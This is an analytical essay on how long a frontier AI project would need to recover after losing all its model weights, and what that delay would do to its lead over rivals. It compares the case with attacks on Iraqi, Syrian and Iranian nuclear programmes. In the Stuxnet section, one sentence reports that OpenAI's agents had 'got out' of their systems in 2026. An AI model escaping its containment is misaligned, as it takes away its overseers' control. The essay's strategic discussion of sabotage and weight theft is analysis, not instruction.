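The next table changes one assumption at a time in the middle estimate for a project that loses all its models and nothing else.

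| Change | New total |
|---|---|
| No change | 194 days |
| Pretraining takes 66 days | 167 days |
| Pretraining takes 150 days | 251 days |
| Only 100,000 chips are available, so pretraining takes 186 days | 287 days |
| Post-training takes 21 days | 159 days |
| Post-training takes 107 days | 245 days |
| Pretraining fails halfway and starts again | 241 days |
| A security overhaul stops training for 75 days | 238 days |
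| Staff have no useful AI model to help restore the pipeline | 234 days |
| The project holds the finished model back for four months | 300 days |

If the project loses only its weights, the delay depends most on pretraining time, which depends mainly on how many chips the project can commit. The second most important factor is the amount of reinforcement learning, including how much of it saved answers can replace. If the project loses more than its weights, whether its code and data survive matters more than either factor, since losing everything except staff and chips adds about five to nine months.

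A failed run and a long security review would each add about a month and a half. The security estimate applies if training has to wait for an overhaul about as long as Anthropic's and staff finish restoring the pipeline during the overhaul. A project could avoid some of the wait by securing one cluster first and starting the run there.

The four-month hold is different because the project already has the finished model. The four-month figure is based on Amodei's statement, quoted by Tech Trenches, that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June. A company that held back a model could still use it internally, and a state project with no customers might not be affected.

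Anthropic also wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Tech Trenches; its own rule now requires 14. Such a law could add 46 to 76 days to work on the next model if it applied to replacements. A government might reasonably exempt a replacement that was no more capable than the lost model, although its weights would be different, which would be a reason to test it again.

An actual project could make a much better estimate than this one because it would know from its logs how long pretraining and reinforcement learning had taken. Its main uncertainties would be how long to spend on security and whether the new run would go as smoothly as the old one.

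## From months of delay to lost lead over rivals

A delay of five months could cost a leading project its lead or leave it still in front, depending on how far ahead it was. The calculation is:

new lead = old lead − leader's delay + follower's slowdown

The last term accounts for what the follower learns from the leader. The follower may distil the leader's models, and it can see from each release which abilities are possible and sometimes how to achieve them. If the leader's models disappear, the follower loses this help until they return.

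The table applies the formula to two leaders that each lose five months, which is close to the 141-day delay estimated for a project that loses everything late in pretraining its next model. A negative lead means the follower arrives first.

| Follower's slowdown | Leader was four months ahead | Leader was seven months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 month | 2 months |
| One month | 0 | 3 months |
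| Two months | 1 month | 4 months |

These slowdowns are invented. A follower that owed a fifth of its progress to the leader would lose one month of progress in every five, but it could probably avoid part of that loss by distilling from someone else's model. Losing access to every leading model might slow it much more. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that Chinese developers' lag of three to six months could grow to as much as nine, as American companies block distillation and the US government restricts access to chips. That is a journalist's forecast, and it doesn't separate the effect of blocking distillation from the effect of restricting chips.

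The formula compares when the two sides reach the next level of ability. Until then, the leader has no model of its own, so even a follower that was seven months behind has a better model. If the follower publishes its weights, the leader can download them and have an equally good model.

Dario Amodei applies similar arithmetic to a deliberate slowdown. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes him as writing that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that don't "will pull ahead".

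### How large the gaps are

Most published measurements compare Chinese models with American ones, or open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. The two comparisons overlap because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) run their own tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and a newer result in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* cover only hacking.

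| Source | Comparison | Period | Follower's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, general ability | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, general ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, general ability | April 2026 | 8 months |
| AISI | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
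| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

On these figures, a five-month delay might leave the leader one month behind the follower or three months ahead, assuming the follower doesn't slow down too.

The method behind the four-month figure favors open-weight models. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which the best model of all wasn't significantly better. It recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted the two models as equal if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. The lag grows to six months if the open-weight model has to score higher outright. The gap in points also suggests a longer lag. Open-weight models were 8 points behind on average, and Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September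 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress.

Some of the disagreement arises because developers release models only every few weeks or months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that the follower's score usually falls between the scores of two of the leader's models. Suppose the leader releases a model scoring 150 in January and one scoring 156 in July, and the follower reaches 153 in October. The follower is nine months behind counting from the January model and three months behind counting from the July one. Drawing a straight line between the two models' scores gives six months, which is the kind of estimate scaling01 prefers.

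CAISI used a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

CAISI tested models on hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and gave the five subjects equal weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months before it. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with models released only two months before it. CAISI's figure is probably more reliable, because it chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that aren't public.

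Public tests seem to favour open-weight models, perhaps because the developers of these models work harder to improve their scores on such tests. *How far behind are open models* estimates that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests suggest. That would raise Epoch AI's figure from four months to nearly eight, in line with CAISI's. But results on private tests may exaggerate the gap, because some of the outside companies that host open-weight models for testers may run them badly.

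AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as closed models released four months before it. AISI also tested models on a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in this attack as a model almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind. In 2025, AISI measured gaps of six to ten months.

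All these comparisons leave out models that developers haven't released. Anthropic reportedly kept Mythos back for four months, so a measured lead of seven months could have been eleven with unreleased models included. Followers may keep models back too, but a developer that publishes its weights to win users has less reason to wait. Total loss would also destroy unreleased models, so the extra lead they provide is equally at risk.

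The measurements also describe only past progress. A lag of seven months means the leader passed the follower's present level seven months ago, but the follower may need more or less time than that to reach the leader's present level. AISI makes this point about Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. Its figures don't predict whether open-weight models will make the same jumps. The formula should use the time the follower will actually need, such as ten months, even if the measured lag is seven.

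### How often first place changes hands

News reports give a much less stable picture. In July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had beaten the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at designing web pages and other user interfaces. Until then, American officials had taken comfort from estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 ranked third on a broader index in July but had dropped to ninth by mid-September, as American companies released newer models.

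Kimi K3 was also much weaker at hacking than those first reports might suggest. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In a test with 41 real flaws in browser software, it never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so about 20 times on average. For a rival state worried about cyberweapons, this gap matters more than the one in web design.

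Comparisons of raw scores are especially hard to convert into months. According to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*, Bloomberg Intelligence found that the best Chinese model was 3% behind in October 2026, down from 15% earlier in the year. A month or so later, Tom's Hardware reported that the best Chinese model scored 47 on another index and the best American one 65, a gap of 28%. The gap also depends heavily on the test. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 6 percentage points on graduate-level science questions, where both scored at least 90%, and by 34 points on a private test of rewriting programs in another language.

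The choice of test may also explain why sources disagree about which country's models have led. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) quotes Stanford University's AI Index as finding that American and Chinese models "have traded the lead multiple times since early 2025". On Epoch AI's index, however, every model that set a new record between 2023 and the end of 2025 was American.

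Among American companies, the lead changes more often. On Epoch AI's index, Google overtook OpenAI in November 2025, fell behind in December, went ahead again in February 2026 and lost first place two weeks later. Some of these margins were smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, so the companies were nearly level. Anthropic was close behind them.

A five-month delay would therefore put almost any American company behind its domestic rivals. It would reduce the American lead over China by much less, because the other American companies would carry on working. An attack would reduce a country's lead by five months only if it hit several developers, or hit one project that was well ahead of the country's others, as a secret state project could be.

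### Why the same delay can cost one leader more than another

Suppose a leader that was four months ahead of its rival is now one month behind, but still has its chips and staff. If these let it make six months' progress in the time its rival makes five, it will catch up after five months. Without that advantage, it could stay behind indefinitely.

American developers probably have an advantage in chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-5, though it calls that figure speculative. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out almost six months later, scored 148 to GPT-5's 150 on the index, and took less than a tenth as much computation to train. So a follower can match an existing model with far less computation. Surpassing the best existing model probably takes much more, since Mertens and colleagues found that computation accounts for most of the difference in performance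 at the frontier.

This could leave the follower unable to use its opening. New American rules make it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips in other Asian countries, and Z.ai has reportedly postponed releases as a result, according to Tom's Hardware. DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei chips. A developer in this position might get a five-month opening and spend most of it waiting for hardware. But Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence thinks Chinese researchers' skill at getting more out of domestic chips casts doubt on America's long-term supremacy, Mint reports.

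The history of the gap partly supports both sides. The American lead hasn't grown steadily, as it should have if chips were all that mattered. One explanation is that followers have made up for their lack of chips by copying, through distillation and published methods. If so, a follower that took the lead would lose much of that help, while the old leader could start learning from the new one. The new leader would also have good reason to stop publishing its weights.

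It's also unclear how much a lead of a given size matters. The leader that started seven months ahead is still two months ahead, which might be plenty if the rival is short of chips but very little otherwise. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States needed to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks the usual implicit answer is "the larger, the better", and that it comes more from fear of losing a race than from evidence of what Chinese developers can do.

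### When AI does the research

As defenders of MAIM argue, a small lead could become much more valuable once AI systems do most AI research. If AI makes research *s* times as fast, a lead of *L* months is worth *s* × *L* months of progress at the old pace. The next table shows this calculation for the two leaders, before and after a five-month delay. It assumes that the follower isn't slowed and that both speed up equally once they automate their research.

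| Lead | At the old pace | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven months, before the loss | 7 months | 14 months | 70 months |
| Two months, after the loss | 2 months | 4 months | 20 months |
| Four months, before the loss | 4 months | 8 months | 40 months |
| One month behind, after the loss | −1 month | −2 months | −10 months |

At 14 points a year, four months of progress raises the top score on Epoch AI's index by about 5 points, and 40 months raises it by 47. GPT-5.5 scores 32 points higher than the first version of GPT-4, which was released three years earlier. If research were ten times as fast, a four-month gap would equal 40 months of progress at today's pace, and a rival that would hardly notice the gap today might find it overwhelming.

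The table assumes a single jump in speed. If each improvement makes the next one come sooner, the gap keeps widening even after the follower has automated its own research. Suppose speed starts at the old pace and doubles every two months. The progress made after *t* months, measured in months at the old pace, is:

progress = (2 ÷ ln 2) × (2^(t ÷ 2) − 1)

A leader that starts one month early is ahead by 1.2 months of progress at the old pace when the follower starts. Six months later it is ahead by 9.6 months of such progress, although the follower is still only one month behind on the calendar. Delaney notes that chips and algorithms could still improve by many orders of magnitude, so the process could go a long way. He adds that a side with a large enough lead could use it to interfere with its rivals' AI development, which would make the gap harder to close.

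So far there is little sign of a speed-up this large. Anthropic said in the summer of 2026 that AI had sped up its research, but by less than a factor of two. Epoch AI's index has risen in a straight line since late 2024, even though models have been doing a growing share of the work. Neither fact rules out a later acceleration, and the index could miss one that began with unreleased models. But if research moves at less than twice its ordinary speed, a two-month lead amounts to less than four months of ordinary progress, which is smaller than any gap Epoch AI measured between China and the United States from 2023 to 2025.

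The spread of methods would also narrow the gap. If researchers change jobs and talk to each other, the follower gets some of the leader's discoveries without making them itself. Discoveries that AI systems make inside a closed project would probably spread less, since fewer people would know or understand them. A leader that expected a decisive advantage would have reason to stop releasing its best models, which would leave the follower less to copy even if no weights were lost.

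Theft could close the gap much more quickly. Delaney argues that a large lead may never develop if the follower can keep stealing weights well into the period of rapid progress. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM counts theft as a form of sabotage because it narrows the capability gap between states. The worst case for the leader is that a rival steals its weights and the leader then loses its own copies. The rival already has the leader's best model and so starts level with it, which means a five-month delay puts the leader five months behind, however far ahead it was before the theft.

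A project also needs chips to win, because they limit how many AI researchers it can run and how many experiments those researchers can carry out. Delaney makes this point about China, which might not keep up with the United States even with the same models. Suppose automation makes the original leader's research ten times as fast but the follower's only four times as fast, because it has fewer chips. If the follower starts one month early, it makes as much progress before the leader starts as it would have made in four months at the old pace. The leader then gains six months of such progress on the follower every month, so it catches up in about three weeks.

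### If the follower loses its weights instead

When the follower suffers the loss, its delay adds to the lead, and anything it saves by copying comes off again:

new lead = old lead + follower's delay − time saved by copying

A follower that is four months behind the leader and loses another five would be nine months behind. If distilling from the leader's models shortened its post-training by a month, it would be eight months behind.

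A follower usually has more to copy from than a leader does. A leader that loses everything can replace its best model only with a weaker one, perhaps four to eight months behind. A Chinese developer could choose among recent models from Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, one of which might be nearly as good as the model it had lost. If the developer had published its own weights, it could download them again and would lose only its unreleased work.

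Retraining may be quicker too, because followers have been using much less computation. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At the speed per chip assumed earlier, 10,000 H100s could repeat that in about three weeks. Newer models such as Kimi K3 are larger and would take longer. A follower with few chips might also have to stop most of its other work to free up 10,000 of them.

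Copying from the leader is getting harder. The Korea Times reports that in September 2026 the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation. Anthropic described stronger defences in October, and Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is struggling because American models now hide more of their reasoning. If these defences work, a follower that lost its weights would have to rely on open-weight models and its own saved data, and it would lose most of the month that copying would have saved.

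## What attacks on nuclear programmes destroyed and how long they delayed them

No AI project appears to have lost every copy of its weights, so there is no recovery to study. The closest historical evidence comes from attacks on nuclear programmes, which Hendrycks and Khoja also use as a comparison for MAIM. These attacks mostly destroyed equipment, which an AI project that lost its weights but kept its staff would still have. The usual lesson from the attacks is that a state can rebuild its facilities because bombs can't remove what its scientists know. That lesson may not apply to the AI project, because the weights it lost would themselves be a kind of knowledge.

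### Who says that knowledge can't be bombed

Mohamed ElBaradei repeated this point for years while he led the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog. Democracy Now!'s *IAEA Chief El Baradei Warns Against Military Action Against Iran* (2007) quotes him: "You cannot bomb knowledge, as I said before." He thought Iran already knew how to enrich uranium, though he didn't know whether it could do so on an industrial scale. RFE/RL (2009) reported his estimate that bombing would delay Iran's programme by two years at most. In a later essay, he wrote that knowledge cannot be "obliterated", the word President Trump used for the effect of the 2025 strikes on Iran.

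Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, and uranium for a bomb is normally enriched to about 90%. Iran enriches uranium in centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at very high speed.

Other experts have made the same argument about Iran. Fuhrmann and Kreps's *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012) says the country had enough skilled people to rebuild destroyed facilities fairly quickly. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association has also argued that strikes would leave Iran's knowledge intact. Middle East Forum's *Is It True That Iran's Nuclear Knowledge Can't Be Bombed Away* quotes her and disagrees, arguing that an attack could reverse Iran's progress if a separate campaign removed the scientists through defection or assassination. It argues for a policy rather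 than studying past attacks, and it accepts that destroying the buildings wouldn't be enough.

ElBaradei's phrase is only about knowledge. To rebuild, a state also needs parts, materials and leaders who think the effort is worthwhile. Four attacks show how much these other conditions matter.

| Attack | What it destroyed | What survived | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, Iraq, 1981 | A reactor supplied by France, before it began operating | Scientists, some reactor parts and several kilograms of enriched uranium | From almost none to 15 years |
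| Al-Kibar, Syria, 2007 | An alleged reactor | Little that Syria is known to have used | Open-ended, because Syria never rebuilt it |
| Stuxnet, Iran, 2009–10 | Nearly 1,000 of 9,000 centrifuges at one plant | The other centrifuges, the uranium and the staff | Slight or none |
| Strikes on Iran from June 2025 | Three enrichment plants; Israel also killed leading scientists | Probably most or all of the enriched uranium | About six months on American intelligence estimates, years on some others |

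### Osirak, the reactor that Iraq never rebuilt

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli aircraft destroyed the larger of two reactors at Osirak in less than two minutes. A reactor turns some of its uranium into plutonium, one of the two main materials for bombs. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, said in 2002 that the raid had delayed Iraq's programme by as much as 15 years. Reiter argues in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* (2005) that it caused no substantial delay.

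Nobody disputes that the raid wrecked the reactor, but people disagree about what Iraq would have done with it, and estimates of how much plutonium the reactor could have made differ enormously. The last column shows how long Iraq would have needed to make 5 kg of plutonium, the amount Reiter gives for the most sophisticated bomb design.

| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
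|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraq | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7.5 months |
| Jeremy Tamsett, a defender of the raid | 25 kg | 2.4 months |

The CIA thought a modified reactor could make as much as 10 kg of plutonium a year, but that France or the IAEA would probably notice the change. Shortly after the raid, the Congressional Research Service estimated that Iraq would most likely have needed 10 to 30 years to make enough plutonium for one warhead.

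Even the lower estimates assume that Iraq could have evaded the inspectors, which Reiter thinks unlikely. To produce enough plutonium for one bomb, Iraq would have had to move highly radioactive rods about 1,200 times while French technicians were working at the site. France also supplied the fuel and could have stopped deliveries. If Reiter is right, the reactor would never have produced a bomb, so losing it in the raid delayed Iraq very little. An AI project would similarly lose little time if it lost a model it was about to replace.

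The raid also seems to have made Saddam Hussein more determined. He freed Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from prison and later put him in charge of a secret weapons programme. According to Reiter, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. It turned to uranium enrichment, and Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis how to disguise and disperse their buildings.

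Tamsett draws the opposite conclusion from the same history. He argues that Iraq still had no bomb in 1991 because the raid had forced it to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which proved too difficult. Reiter replies that Iraq was making real progress. By August 1990 it had one working centrifuge and plans for 1,000. Jafar expected to have enough enriched uranium for one bomb by 1993 or 1994, but Iraqi scientists still had several weapon design problems to solve.

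*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011), which draws on several new Iraqi sources, takes a middle position. It finds that the attack triggered a new covert weapons programme but also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. The article, as quoted by USC Dornsife, describes Iraq's nuclear effort before the attack as "both directionless and disorganized". A decade after the attack, after much inefficiency, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

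Whether Iraq already had a weapons programme is still unclear. Reiter reports that Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb in December 1979, but his source is the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi physicist whom several people have accused of exaggerating. Saddam did say publicly in 1975 that buying the French reactors was a first step towards an Arab atomic weapon. He may therefore have wanted a bomb long before 1981 without much of a plan for building one.

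On Braut-Hegghammer's account, the raid could have delayed Iraq's work on the plutonium route by years and still have brought the country closer to a bomb than its earlier effort would have. Iraq's scientists survived the raid, but they couldn't replace the reactor without a foreign supplier. France refused to provide another. Iraq began designing its own in secret in 1985, but the design never got beyond theoretical studies, and Iraq had largely abandoned it by 1988.

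### Syria, a programme that did not recover

In 2007 Israel bombed a site at al-Kibar in Syria that it believed contained a reactor. Syria never rebuilt the site and isn't known to have tried another way of making a bomb.

Fuhrmann and Kreps argue that the attack on Syria worked better than one on Iran would because Syria had concentrated its facilities in one place and depended on foreign help. In the policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (Belfer Center, 2011), Braut-Hegghammer argues more broadly that a state that has mastered advanced nuclear technology can rebuild faster than one that has only begun research. The advanced state has also invested more, and powerful people inside it have an interest in continuing. A beginner may decide that starting again costs too much, and may struggle to find a supplier.

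Syria's failure to rebuild doesn't show how long rebuilding would have taken. Its leaders may have feared a second attack, and a civil war began in 2011. One strike can end a programme if the state doesn't try to rebuild it, but a leading AI project would probably try if it still had its staff, its chips and a rival close behind.

### Stuxnet and the centrifuges at Natanz

Stuxnet was a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant. *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) calls it the first computer network attack known to have caused physical damage across international boundaries. According to *A Fierce Domain*, a history of conflict in cyberspace, it made nearly 1,000 of the plant's 9,000 centrifuges unusable.

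That is about 11% of the machines. If they had stood idle for a year while the rest ran normally, Iran would have lost about 40 days of output. The actual loss would have been smaller if Iran replaced them sooner, or larger if engineers had to stop healthy machines to find the fault.

The Cato Institute, an American think tank, notes that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kg in 2008 to 8,271 kg in 2013. It quotes Jon Lindsay, who wrote the 2013 article, as saying that Stuxnet produced "only a temporary slow-down" at best. The growth is good evidence that Stuxnet didn't cripple the programme, but the stock might have grown somewhat faster without the worm.

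In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, Barzashka (2013) considers the evidence for Stuxnet's impact circumstantial and inconclusive, and thinks the attack may even have benefited Iran. Datamation's *Stuxnet May Have Strengthened Iran's Nuclear Capabilities* reports two of her reasons: the worm exposed weaknesses that Iran might otherwise have missed, and production rose in the year after its discovery. The rise might have had other causes, so it is hard to be sure that Iran gained overall. But operators who survive an attack often learn from it, as OpenAI did in 2026 when it searched its research systems for flaws after its agents had got out.

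Abecassis uses the 11% figure in his essay for MIRI to argue that a similar attack on AI chips would only slow a project down. Each chip, like each centrifuge, does part of the work, so losing some of them reduces the project's output. The comparison doesn't extend to copies of the weights, because a project that lost 11% of them, or even 99%, could copy one of the others and lose almost no time.

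### Iran after June 2025

In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities during a 12-day war. The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say* (2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating at the time. Before the war, American intelligence agencies thought Iran could probably produce the uranium for a bomb and build one in three to six months. Afterwards, they raised the estimate to between nine months and a year.

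The midpoints of those ranges are six months apart, a far shorter delay than the damage to the buildings might suggest. The estimates are of how long the work would take if Iran decided to do it, not of when Iran will have a bomb. Iran denies wanting one, and both the IAEA and American intelligence agencies say it halted its work on a warhead in 2003.

A second war began on 28 February 2026, and the two sides agreed a truce on 7 April. The fighting did not change the American estimate, partly because the United States had mostly attacked Iran's leadership and conventional forces. Some analysts also thought there were few important nuclear targets left that were easy and safe to destroy. Eric Brewer, a former American intelligence analyst, told Reuters that, as far as anyone knew, Iran still had all its nuclear material, probably deep underground where American bombs couldn't reach it.

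That material includes about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which is much of the reason the delay was short. In 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. Enriching to 60% means removing about 988 of the other atoms, and going on to 90% means removing only about 4 more. By the standard measure of enrichment work, roughly 99% of the work needed for a bomb is already done at 60%. Iran was in a position similar to that of an AI project that has lost much of its computing cluster but still has a checkpoint from near the end of its training run.

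Officials gave very different estimates soon after the June 2025 strikes. Trump said the strikes had obliterated the programme, Israel's Atomic Energy Commission said they had delayed it by many years, and the Pentagon estimated a delay of one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's current head, said Iran could have some centrifuges enriching uranium again within months. These statements are partly about different things, since a state could restart a few centrifuges long before it rebuilt its plants. The governments that ordered the strikes also had an interest in describing them as a success.

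Fourteen months later, the larger claims looked doubtful. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (August 2026) reported that officials and nuclear experts thought the strikes had significantly slowed the programme but not eliminated it. Ellie Geranmayeh of the European Council on Foreign Relations said that "the capability is largely still there". The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that 265 to 287 kg of the uranium might be buried at Isfahan, with up to 80 kg at Fordow and the rest at Natanz. Most of it is in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, which Iran could move without large vehicles if it could reach them.

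Nobody outside Iran can check these estimates properly. IAEA inspectors used to visit Iranian sites almost daily, but Iran has kept them out of the bombed plants since June 2025. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that they could visit only the Bushehr nuclear plant in September 2026. By November, the agency couldn't confirm the location or condition of the 440 kg, or of some 8,600 kg of less enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The US State Department was offering $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work.

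Iran may also have an enrichment plant that nobody has inspected. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes the plant, which is at Isfahan and which Iran declared in 2025. The American estimate may be too long if the plant contains working centrifuges, or too short if the uranium is harder to reach, or the dead scientists were harder to replace, than the agencies think.

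### The wider record

*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) studied 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. It found evidence that peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme, but only modestly. Wartime attacks were less successful because they often missed their targets or the attackers didn't know where the important sites were. In the 1991 Gulf War, for example, the United States and its allies didn't know about some of Iraq's nuclear plants.

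The finding about peacetime attacks rests on very little evidence, since the only peacetime strikes in the period were those on Iraq and Syria. Iraq's delay is disputed and Syria never tried again, so the two cases can't establish a typical delay. The 2025 strikes on Iran hit a more advanced programme, but their outcome is still uncertain.

Kreps and Fuhrmann also found that the attacks that delayed a programme came well before a bomb was imminent. Braut-Hegghammer's distinction between beginners and advanced programmes may help explain this, because a state that has nearly finished has less to relearn.

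Some attacks worked by destroying a bottleneck. In 1942 and 1943, Norwegian resistance fighters and the Allies attacked a heavy water plant at Vemork in occupied Norway. Germany needed heavy water for its reactor design and had no other source, so its scientists' knowledge couldn't make up for the loss.

### How nuclear know-how can disappear

The claim that attacks can't destroy knowledge has a serious challenger. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that designing a nuclear weapon depends on tacit knowledge. They draw on the history of how the weapons spread and on designers' recollections. The argument runs roughly as follows:

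1. Documents record only part of what designers know, and new designers learn the rest by working with experienced ones.
2. If design work stops, nobody learns this part.
3. When the last experienced designers die, their tacit knowledge is gone, even if every document survives.
4. A later programme would therefore have to reinvent some of the work and couldn't simply copy it.

They say the world could "uninvent" nuclear weapons in this qualified sense. According to an article in The Independent about their work, even an experienced scientist may need face-to-face teaching or long trial and error to repeat a difficult procedure.

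This doesn't fully contradict ElBaradei. He was talking about enriching uranium, which many Iranian engineers can do, whereas MacKenzie and Spinardi mainly discuss weapons design, a job for a few specialists. The loss they describe also happens over decades, as people retire and die. An attack on a building wouldn't cause it unless the work then stopped for so long that the staff scattered.

Killing the specialists could cause the same loss much faster. David Albright, a former UN nuclear inspector, said in a Reuters report republished by The Straits Times that "knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed". He thinks the deaths of Iran's leading scientists have made it much less certain that Iran could build a bomb that worked as intended. The American estimate of nine months to a year may not fully reflect this, because counting centrifuges is easier than judging how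 much know-how a team has lost.

A weapons programme also needs more than tacit knowledge. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article by Dennis in the CIA's journal, lists other requirements, including bomb material, scientists, processing plants, money and an institution that can manage a large construction project. Iraq in 1990 had thousands of scientists and plenty of money but very little bomb material. A team's knowledge survives an attack more easily than its supplies do, but the team can't build a weapon without both.

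Losing the weights wouldn't disperse an AI project's staff or stop its work. The middle estimate for recovering from a total loss is about six and a half months, and engineers are unlikely to forget how to train a model in that time. The risk of losing that knowledge would be greater if many of them left for a rival.

### Weights are more like enriched uranium than like a plant

People naturally compare losing an AI model with losing a nuclear facility. The closer comparison is with the enriched uranium that a facility produces.

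| | Enrichment programme | AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Centrifuges | Chips |
| Input | Natural uranium | Training data |
| Method | Centrifuge designs and operating skill | Recipe, code and staff skill |
| Product | Enriched uranium | Weights |

The 2025 strikes on Iran destroyed equipment but probably left the main product, enriched uranium, intact. An AI project that lost all its weights would lose its main product and keep its equipment. Iran's experience is therefore better evidence about losing chips than about losing weights. The simulation of strikes on computing power also covers the loss of chips.

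The unchanged American estimate suggests that setting Iran back much further would require destroying or removing its enriched uranium. This stock matters so much because Iran has already lost its main plants. With the uranium, it would need only a small plant to finish the enrichment. If its plants were intact, it could start replacing any lost uranium at once. The estimate therefore doesn't show that losing weights is more serious than losing chips, though losing both would be much worse than losing either, as with uranium and plants.

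An owner can also copy weights, whereas each extra kilogram of enriched uranium takes more centrifuge work. The 440 kg is enough for about ten bombs, so an attack that destroyed half of it would leave enough for about five. If an attack destroyed half the copies of a model, the owner would still have the whole model. Total loss is therefore an even stronger assumption for weights than for uranium.

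Iraq's nuclear programme also depended more on foreign supplies than retraining a model would. To rebuild Osirak, Iraq needed a French reactor and French fuel, and its later centrifuge programme relied on technology from West Germany. A foreign government could delay either project by refusing to sell. An AI project retraining its model on its own chips needs hardly anything from outside except electricity. Export controls could slow its next expansion, but they could delay the retraining only if too many chips failed and the project had no spares.

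### Knowledge in a form that can be destroyed

ElBaradei's phrase is most clearly wrong about the weights themselves. They contain what the model has learned, including patterns in language, facts about the world and ways of solving problems. Much of this knowledge exists nowhere else in usable form, because the staff never learned it and couldn't write it down, so destroying every copy of the weights would destroy it.

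Nuclear programmes have nothing quite like trained model weights. Enriched uranium takes a lot of work to produce, but it contains no knowledge. A designer's tacit knowledge is a closer match, because it too depends on long training and nobody can fully explain it. But nobody can copy an experienced designer, and a replacement may need many years of practice, whereas a project can train a replacement model in months by running a recorded process on saved data.

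So the destroyed knowledge can be recovered as long as the knowledge of how to produce it survives. The nuclear lesson applies best to AI on this point, because a developer's engineers know how to train a model just as Iran's engineers know how to build and run centrifuges. If anything, the developer should recover more reliably, because its code carries out most of the process exactly as before, while a centrifuge design still needs people who can make the parts accurately.

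The exception is a model that does much of the project's research. Destroying it would be more like destroying the plant and killing some of the scientists in the same attack. The project could still retrain the model if its human staff understood the process, so the comparison with MacKenzie and Spinardi's lost designers holds only if the staff no longer understood it.

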